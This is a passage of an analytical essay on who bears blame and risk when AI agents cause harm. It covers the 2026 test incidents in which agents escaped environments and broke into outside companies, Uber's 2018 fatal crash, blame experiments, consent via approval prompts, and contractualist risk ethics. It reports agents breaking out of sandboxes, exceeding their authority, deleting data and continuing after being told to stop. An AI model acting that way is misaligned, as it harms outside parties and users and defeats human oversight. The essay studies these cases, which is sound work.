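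The other explanation is that the models behaved badly once they had the chance. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was blaming both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and recklessness. In September, Anthropic shifted the emphasis to the models. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real and pursued their task even when this could cause harm.

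Several experiments led to this revision. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. The researchers then restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the harmful package, and added signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test about 45% of the time, as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

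Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Further proof that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour. When researchers inserted a notice that access was not permitted, the share of re-runs in which the model acted against the company's website fell from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. Clearer instructions might therefore have protected this company, which gives the first explanation some support.

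In July, Anthropic was optimistic partly because the internal research model had stopped. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the company involved may have been lucky.

These results are limited because Anthropic was judging its own models, relied heavily on other AI models to classify the behaviour of its own, and worked from edited records that could not fully reproduce the tests. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

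The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But internet access does not by itself cause a break-in. AISI gave its agents access in all 122 runs and found no unsanctioned action in 112 of them. Impossible tasks also seem to have contributed. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Two of Anthropic's models went beyond their assignment after losing their assigned target, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times but could not because of another configuration error. In some of AISI's runs, though, agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

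Of these incidents, OpenAI's is the hardest to explain as a simple configuration error, because the agents got out of the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Some security researchers blamed the company for failing to isolate that environment. OpenAI attributes the incident to the models' conduct and to its own missing safeguards.

The Next Web argues that what OpenAI owes depends on what caused the incident. It suggests that if an engineer made a mistake, the company owes an apology rather than a fund for the whole field. That may be a fair answer to Delangue's request for computing power, but an engineer's mistake would not necessarily reduce what OpenAI owes Hugging Face for Hugging Face's own losses, since rebuilding a server costs the same whatever the cause.

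### Who gained and who was exposed

In Hansson's terms, the developers and AISI were the decision-makers, and the developers and the public were the beneficiaries. Hugging Face, the Modal customer and the user whose account Opus 4.7 deleted were exposed to the risk without being asked. As members of the public, they also gain from safer models, but no more than people who lost nothing.

The testers reply that untested models might expose far more people. If a developer released a model without knowing how well it could hack, criminals might find out first, and anyone with a computer could become a target. AISI argues that its tests exist to reveal this kind of behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so abandoning its own tests would not remove the danger. When OpenAI's agents broke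 out, they also exposed flaws in the software server they had used, which OpenAI reported to the server's maker, JFrog, so that other customers could be protected.

This is a good argument for testing, but it does not justify every risk the tests created. Anthropic gained nothing from an internet connection it did not know was open, and it accepts that checking the connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI could have monitored its agents and stopped any that left the test, and still learned what they could do inside it.

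AISI faced a harder choice because it wanted to know what a model could do with the same internet access as a human attacker. Blocking internet access would have protected the software maintainers but made the test less realistic. AISI had accepted the risk of allowing access with earlier models and concedes that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

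## Who is blamed when no person chose the harm

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic chose the outside companies that their agents broke into in 2026. Punishing an agent makes little sense, and the people behind it did not order what it did. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a case in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed, and they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

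### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from what makes it fair to hold someone responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it and the manufacturer answers if it does something else. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
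3. A machine that learns in service changes its own rules, so the manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour. The operator cannot supervise it either if it works too fast or has better information than a person.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, which learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias considers it unrealistic for society to give up such machines.

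In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to an imagined autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not predict or control the choice, and the officer who launched it did not pick the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too young to be responsible. He believes that in a just war someone must be responsible for each death, and so concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

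*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to current AI agents, on the grounds that users, developers and deployers do not fully control them. It also mentions the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish this problem from a true responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people, a crew member had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out each one's share.

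Many disputes about AI agents are more like the ferry case. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses who should be held responsible for an agent's harmful act. The candidates include the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to a computer and the company that trained the model, both of whom had made decisions that someone could question.

### Replies to the argument

Lauwaert and Oimann deny that responsibility requires control at the moment of the harm. Suppose a driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer, but most people would hold them responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows it might kill civilians, even if nobody can predict when. Lauwaert and Oimann think the child soldier example supports the opposite of Sparrow's conclusion, since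 most people would blame the officer who armed the child.

The disagreement is about how specific the foresight has to be. Matthias rejected statistical foresight because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not rule out an error by any one of them. But the driver with epilepsy also has only a rough idea of the odds. People blame the decision to take the risk, and what matters for that decision is the odds.

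In the tank example, the inspection contractor knows that its robot will miss some thin patches, so a leak is foreseeable even though nobody can say which patch will cause it. If the robot learned to open a neighbouring tank's drain valve, perhaps nobody could have foreseen it. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may exist in such a case.

This reply does not always identify someone to blame. If running the risk was reasonable, the contractor may deserve no blame for the leak. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) regard the harm in such a case as blameless and see no responsibility gap. Where blame is appropriate, they assign it indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the real question is whether people have built the machine to an acceptable level of risk.

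Another reply, proposed by Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever a military robot does. Because the officer would have volunteered, this partly answers Sparrow's worry that punishing an officer for a machine's choice would be unfair. But an officer who took every precaution has still done nothing wrong, and a promise can create a duty to explain or to pay without making the person who gave it blameworthy.

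Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can have a duty to answer for a harm even if they made no promise and were not at fault. If a careful lorry driver hits a child through bad luck, the parents may still ask for an explanation, and a driver who dismissed the death as nothing to do with them would wrong the family again. On Kiener's account, people must answer for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it. With a driverless lorry, that could include engineers, testers, safety consultants and users, so he speaks of an "abundance" of responsibility. The parents could ask any of these people for an explanation, even if perhaps none of them was to blame.

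### The moral crumple zone

These arguments are about who deserves blame, but someone else may be blamed. Lauwaert and Oimann call the user the "most obvious culprit", but the user may know less about the machine than anyone who built it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

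One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but they were working from wrong information. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

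### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Elish's article opens with a crash from a year earlier. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looking down towards it. The driver looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

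Uber designed the system not to brake hard to reduce the impact when a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the safety driver to step in. It also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. With that braking on, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 Volvo simulations, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

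The board voted 3-0 that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's lax oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was harsher on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

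An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and no engineer was charged. But the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

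The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the safety driver had a clear view of her task, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. But the board also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, calls it surprising that the board accepted this and still named her inattention as the probable cause. Uber could have foreseen that a person watching a car drive itself would lose concentration, and it had removed a safeguard that did not depend on her. She was the only person convicted, though the people who made those decisions also deserved some of the blame.

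Nobody chose Herzberg's death, but choices by both the safety driver and Uber had made it more likely, so there was no responsibility gap in this case.

### Experiments on blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people divide blame when a human and a machine share the driving. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a person or a machine.

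When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved, participants blamed the backup about equally whether it was a person or a machine. When the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, both were at fault, and participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study (786 participants) and 13 points in the second (382 participants). A machine doing the main driving was rated 57 for blame with a human backup but 68 with a machine backup, although it had made the same mistake. The gap disappeared in a third study (586 participants), in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

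In the Uber crash, the machine was the main driver and its human backup was inattentive. The machine's blame score combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so having a human on board also reduced the blame on the manufacturer. Awad and colleagues warn that if juries react this way, manufacturers could have too little reason to fix faulty machines.

A workplace study seems to show the opposite. Researchers showed 164 people several accidents involving a worker and a robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous*. Participants usually blamed the worker if the worker was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the worker was only monitoring it. The two results are compatible if the monitoring worker had made no obvious mistake, because people may excuse someone who was only monitoring but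 still blame someone who missed a clear chance to prevent a death.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested a story closer to the 2026 break-ins. A user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, some participants read that the user had ordered the hacking, and they gave the user an average of 87 and the AI 47.

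Another version added a developer that had skipped security tests. Participants then saw the user as less of a cause, but their view of the AI hardly changed, and they judged the developer to be about as much of a cause as the AI. Blaming the AI did not stop people from blaming the developer once they knew about the skipped tests. All these experiments used short written stories in which the facts were clear, as they seldom are in real accidents.

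Delegating to a machine may also change how people behave before any harm occurs. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying could earn them more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead gave a machine a broad goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. With a vague goal, they could profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. The stakes were small and nobody was in danger, but the result suggests that even when no person chose a harm, someone may still have given instructions that allowed it.

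### The dispute over "rogue" agents

In November 2026, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states were investigating OpenAI. That month, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) objected to how people were describing the break-in, in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability in OpenAI–Hugging Face*. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" attributes the harm to the machine and helps the company prepare its defence. They see a model's outputs as the result of human decisions and want investigators to start with what managers knew and did.

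Their evidence is a 64-day timeline that starts with the first warnings in late May. OpenAI took three days to shut down the research models after confirming that its models were involved in the break-in, and one version was still running on July 29.

Evidence from Anthropic's re-runs and the British tests indicates that neither confusion about the target nor internet access fully explains what the agents did. This is the basis for treating model behaviour as a cause in its own right. A fault in the model matters for safety because it could reappear after release, when the agent is no longer in a test environment. Investigators could miss it if they looked only at passwords, alerts and network settings.

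But even if the model's recklessness was a separate cause, OpenAI can still be to blame for it, because OpenAI trained the models as well as running the tests. Nguyen and colleagues go too far if they mean that studying the model's behaviour is a distraction, since investigators need to know whether the company should have trained the model differently, contained it better or both. Their argument about blame is stronger. Whatever OpenAI could have foreseen in early May, by July 7 it had seen agents get around their restrictions more than once, and it restarted the tests anyway.

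## What the user's acceptance of risk covers

OpenAI can be blamed because it knew of a risk and took it anyway. The same reasoning can count against the person who gets hurt. In *Assumption of Risk, After All*, Dorfman (2014) describes it as common sense that people cannot complain about harm they willingly exposed themselves to. A traveller who seeks out authentic local food cannot complain when it makes them ill. Users of AI agents also accept risks when they sign a contract or click "approve", but they often know less about those risks than the traveller does about theirs.

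### What makes consent valid

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists criteria for valid consent. The person consenting must be free from coercion, pay attention and have true and complete beliefs, and whoever asks for consent must not mislead or dominate them. By these criteria, a principal who sends an AI agent to do a dangerous task must have information, understand it and have a real alternative. The principal also needs authority over whatever is at risk and the power to withdraw.

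In the tank example, the chemical company needs to know how often the robot misses thin patches in tanks like its own, not just that it sometimes does. It also has to understand what that figure means. *Employer’s duty to his workman injured at work* quotes the Victorian judge Lord Justice Bowen, who observed that a person can perceive a danger "without appreciation of the risk". For example, the plant manager may know that the robot misses one patch in fifty without realising that a missed patch could give way once the tank is full.

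People may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described only partial understanding or none.

The company has real alternatives, since it could keep sending a person into the tank or hire another contractor. Consumers often face long terms they cannot negotiate, and Singh thinks this is why they accept whatever is on offer. IMDA's working group of Singapore lawyers feared that consumers and others with little bargaining power would end up accepting most of the risk.

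The company also has the authority to risk its own tank, but not the health of the people beyond the fence. This limit is easier to miss with software. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user tells a coding agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tries to delete the computing job with the most similar name, which might belong to someone else. Even when the agent picks the right files, they may belong to the user's employer.

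The power to withdraw has to work in practice. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete but to wait for her approval before deleting any. The agent apparently lost track of that instruction and began deleting. It kept deleting when she told it to stop, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

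### Accepting the risk and accepting the harm

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", so she took some responsibility for trusting the agent. But she had never agreed to the deletions and had expressly told the agent to wait. A surgical patient consents to the incision, but accepts infection only as a risk. Principals mostly accept harm in the same way, as a possibility they hope never happens.

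Accepting a chance of harm is also different from giving up the right to compensation. Someone who crosses a road full of speeding cars knows the danger but does not forgive the drivers in advance. Dorfman reports that some critics reject the legal doctrine of assumption of risk for this reason, since it can deny people a claim against whoever carelessly created a risk they knew about and voluntarily took. Dorfman defends the doctrine, arguing that freely choosing to face a known risk is enough for it to apply, even without an agreement to release anyone.

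Simons (2002), in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, illustrates the doctrine with a New York case from 1929. The Flopper, a ride at Coney Island, was a moving belt on which people tried to stay upright. A man who had seen others tumble got on, fell and fractured his kneecap. The court rejected his claim. If the padding had been too thin and he had not known it, he would not have assumed that risk, because the traditional defence requires that the person knew of the specific danger.

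A signed waiver can cover careless acts that the signer never thought of. American courts are less willing to enforce waivers for services such as medical care, or for reckless or intentional harm. Many courts no longer treat unwritten assumption of risk as a separate defence. They compare the two sides' fault instead, so a person who unreasonably took a known risk may still recover part of the loss.

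Simons thinks the traditional defence defeated too many claims and would keep it, if at all, for two situations. In the first, the injured person preferred the riskier option, like a passenger who urges a driver to speed. In the second, they asked for help from someone who could have refused, like a stranded motorist who requests a lift from a drunk driver. A user who turns off an agent's safety checks to save time, against the developer's advice, resembles the passenger. A user who keeps the default settings does not, because they never chose the riskier version over a safer one.

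### Approval prompts as consent

Most users almost always say yes to an AI agent's approval prompts, so their approval may not be much better consent than a signed waiver, even though the agent describes one action and waits for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

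A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a careful user who refused only that one would approve 99.9%, while a user who never looked would approve 100%. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they push back on some decisions, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous.

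An experiment gives stronger evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A tester who approved the command without taking it in can hardly have consented to what it would do.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting a live database. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

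People spot danger better when they are looking for it. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from an online game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, even though about 34% of the commands were threats and the players knew it was a test. In ordinary work, threats are rare and people have less reason to expect one.

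Reading a permission prompt does not always tell users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of the incidents. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. That count does not show how risky the setting is, because incident reports leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

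People also don't have time to read everything their agents write. Even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need more than half their working week to do so, according to *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026).

People who set rules in advance for an AI assistant can still approve actions that go beyond its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these extra actions. Another group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the extra actions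 that the assistant asked about. Participants in every group felt that they were in control.

Yan counts these approvals as weak protection, but some may have been genuine consent. A traveller who had not thought of insurance might be glad to have it for $12. The study also involved no real money or messages, so people had little reason to refuse.

Turning prompts off can be a considered choice too. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to prompts because they had confined the agent to an isolated environment. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Someone who has backed up their files and watches the agent may have accepted the risk more deliberately than someone who has clicked "approve" a hundred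 times.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Users who keep that setting no longer approve most actions one by one. They accept in advance any action by the agent that the check allows.

### Risks that nobody can describe

Developers often warn that an agent may act unexpectedly. Some members of IMDA's working group suggested that people who use agents could be taken to have accepted this risk, because agents are known to behave in unforeseen ways and anyone who grants an agent more autonomy can expect more surprises. The argument has some force, since a company that saves money by leaving an agent to work unattended overnight has reason to expect that it might do something nobody planned.

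The warning applies equally to a misspelt email and an emptied bank account, so it gives users almost no basis for a decision. If accepting it counted as consent, users would be consenting to every harm, whatever they knew or understood. IMDA's group also discussed whether disclaimers should "stop" at some point, because otherwise each firm could pass the risk along until it reached the end user.

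The argument from autonomy is also a weak reason to single out the user. The members who proposed it applied it to everyone involved, including those who develop and deploy the agent. If all of them accepted the risk of surprises, we cannot use that acceptance to decide which of them should bear the loss.

Anthropic's automated check applies a stricter standard of authorisation, treating anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program) does not authorise deleting the copies on a shared server. A developer that follows this rule could not easily argue that the user agreed to every deletion by giving the agent freedom to act.

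Warnings can be more precise. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their users' authority in 19.2% of test runs. A user who knows that figure can roughly estimate how often this will happen, at least in tasks like those tested, but not how much harm it could cause.

Knowing the worst possible loss may matter more than knowing every way it could happen. If an agent can reach only one account with $200 in it, the owner can accept losing $200 in any way, including one that nobody has imagined. Similarly, under negligence law as IMDA describes it, a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable type of harm even if nobody could have foreseen how it came about. The chemical company can likewise accept that the robot may damage the tank in a way nobody foresaw. But if the company believed that the robot could not affect anything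 outside the tank, it has not accepted the risk of the robot opening a valve elsewhere on the site.

### Workers who did not choose the machine

The contractor has accepted a business risk, but when the robot jams, the technician who has to go in and free it breathes the vapour. Courts once treated staying in a dangerous job as consent. In a Massachusetts case from 1900 that Simons describes, a worker complained that hatchets could fall from a rack. His employer told him to "use the racks or leave". He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and the court rejected his claim.

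Nine years earlier, Britain's House of Lords had taken the opposite view in *Smith v Baker*. A worker was holding a drill while a crane swung stones overhead, and one struck him. He had known of the danger and complained about it, according to e-lawresources' *Smith v Baker & Sons*. The Lords ruled that continuing to work with that knowledge did not by itself defeat his claim, as Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Smith v Charles Baker & Sons* explains. In a passage from the textbook *Salmond on Torts*, quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the question is whether the worker agreed to free the employer from its duty. On that view, a worker's knowledge of the danger can help show that they agreed but cannot prove it alone.

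A technician's consent to entering the tank means little unless they can refuse without losing pay or their job. Defenders of the older view argued that workers could go elsewhere. Dorfman quotes the legal scholar Francis Bohlen, who wrote in 1906 that an American with one dangerous job could probably find another. That argument overlooks how hard it can be to leave a job, and it is especially weak for a technician who took the job before the robot arrived. In the United States, workers' compensation laws later removed employers' defence that workers had accepted the risk, for a range of workplace injuries.

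### Claims that belong to other people

Neighbours have even less connection to the decision than workers do. The chemical company could agree not to sue the contractor if the robot ruins the tank, and a court might well enforce that promise. But as IMDA notes, a contract ordinarily binds only the parties who made it, so a resident could still sue if the leak damaged their lungs.

Singh argues that, ideally, anyone whom an action might harm should consent to it. The company could hardly get consent from every resident and passer-by, and whether it may expose them to the risk anyway is a separate moral question. The company can give up its own claim for the tank but not the resident's claim for lung damage, however well the plant manager understood the robot.

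## When it is fair to expose people who never agreed

Someone who drives to work, like the chemical company with its tank, cannot ask everyone they might endanger for permission. Nobody could drive, fly a plane or run a railway if putting others at risk always required their consent, but if it never did, anyone could endanger strangers for their own gain.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, found it hard for a theory based on individual rights to say which risks people may impose on others without their consent. He considered a threshold, where an action violates a person's rights once its expected harm to them reaches a fixed amount. But in the tradition he was defending, stealing a single penny already violates someone's rights. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one in a billion chance of death is an expected loss of a penny, and a threshold that low would rule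 out much of ordinary life. Nozick also noticed that the acceptability of a risk does not depend on probability alone. Trains and mines can endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette would if the gun had enough chambers, but people allow trains and mines because they value them.

### A robot on a roof

Suppose a householder has to clear ice from a roof above a public pavement every winter. Doing it by hand carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall. The householder buys a robot that works on its own, and now stays indoors. But the robot sometimes knocks ice over the edge, which gives each of the 500 people who use the pavement a new 1 in 10 million chance of death that winter. Altogether, there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that a passer-by dies, half the householder's previous risk.

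If 20,000 households did the same, each above a different group of 500 people, one passer-by would die each winter on average, instead of two owners. In Hansson's terms, the owners decide and benefit, while the passers-by are only exposed.

### The greatest total benefit

The simplest test is to add up the harms and benefits to everyone. By that test the robots are an improvement, because one death is better than two. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, describes how this way of thinking entered accident law in the nineteenth century. Under what he calls the paradigm of reasonableness, victims must bear the harm from any risk that does society more good than harm. A passer-by's life counts as much as an owner's under this test, so the robots would fail it if they killed three passers-by to save two owners.

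However, adding up expected harms and benefits ignores who suffers the harm. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines that one of two people is bound to get hurt. Tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one of them, but the expected harm is the same, so the sum gives no reason to toss it. A more serious problem is that small benefits add up. If the roofs were so low that no owner had ever been in danger, and the robots only spared owners a cold morning's work, some number of cold mornings would still outweigh a passer-by's death. BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) makes a net benefit only one of four conditions. The others are to look for volunteers or fairly paid risk-takers, to compensate people who come to harm, and to take special care to minimise the risk.

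Since people often want to avoid large disasters even if that means more expected deaths, a machine's designers also have to decide whose attitude to risk it should follow. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a stumbling pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.002 rather than 0.003. Thoma thinks many people would still stay in their lane, to avoid any chance of killing two, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But if a manufacturer's cars faced this choice a million times, staying in lane would kill about 3,000 people instead of 2,000. The right setting may therefore depend on whether the car is acting for its user or for whoever controls the whole fleet.

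### What nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version of contractualism, holds that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection decides the matter, so contractualists do not add up benefits across people. On this view, it would be wrong to kill one person to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because no one person's discomfort compares with a death. Consent is hypothetical, so nobody asks the people exposed to a risk, and what matters is whether any of them would have good grounds to refuse.

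Contractualists disagree about how strongly people can object to being put at risk. On the "ex ante" view, each person's objection is discounted by the probability that they will be harmed. On the "ex post" view, if somebody is sure to suffer the harm, that person's objection counts in full, even if nobody yet knows who it will be.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018) sets out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all, but the virus would leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, each child's expected score is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Frick chooses the second, although about a thousand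 children will die, because it is in every child's interest at the time of the choice.

The robot's owner cannot say that to a passer-by, who gets nothing from the robot. An ex ante contractualist has to compare their objections instead. A passer-by can object to a 1 in 10 million chance of death, while an owner who had to keep clearing the roof by hand could object to a 1 in 10,000 chance, a thousand times greater. The robot is therefore acceptable. But it might also be acceptable if it only spared the owner a cold morning outside, since people often take a 1 in 10 million risk for less. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, calls this a fundamental dilemma, because ex ante contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while ex post contractualism makes most public policy hard to justify.

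Rüger objects that the ex ante view lets ignorance about who will die change which choice is right. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weak and 25 strong. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the strong boxes, leaving the 25 people inside with permanent but fairly minor injuries from flying glass (9.5 on a scale where full health is 10). If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's expected health is then about 9.6 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.5 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view favours the killing. The same reasoning would help a robot maker that knew its machine would kill one passer-by but not which one.

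John Oberdiek's contractualism addresses an earlier question, how to describe the risk. "A robot on a roof" and "a robot on a thawing roof above a bus stop" may both be true descriptions, but the second implies a higher chance of an accident. According to a review of his book *Imposing Risk* on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Oberdiek believes that people have a moral duty to describe the risks they impose in a way they can justify to others. In an earlier paper, he argued that even a risk that comes to nothing can limit a person's autonomy, much as a trap does when it is laid where that person might walk. Another Jotwell reviewer found this unconvincing. A passer-by who never hears of the robot and is never hit by the ice seems to walk as freely as before.

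*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) defends the ex post view. With enough robots on enough roofs, somebody will die, and that person's objection counts in full. But owners would also die without the robots, so the objections are equally strong, and Endörfer would allow the robots because they would save more people than they kill. If the robots only spared owners a cold morning, he would forbid them. Both answers seem right, but the same reasoning would forbid many everyday activities, including flights over houses, unless the victims could receive enough compensation. Endörfer accepts that result where the harm is death, because nobody can compensate for it.

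The ex post answer also depends on how many cases are counted together. A single robot will probably never kill anyone, but the 20,000 robots together have about a 63% chance of killing somebody in one winter and are almost certain to do so within ten winters. Endörfer judges the general permission rather than the single act, so an owner cannot defend the risk by citing only one roof, but somebody still has to decide how broad the permission is. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

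### Risks that people impose on each other

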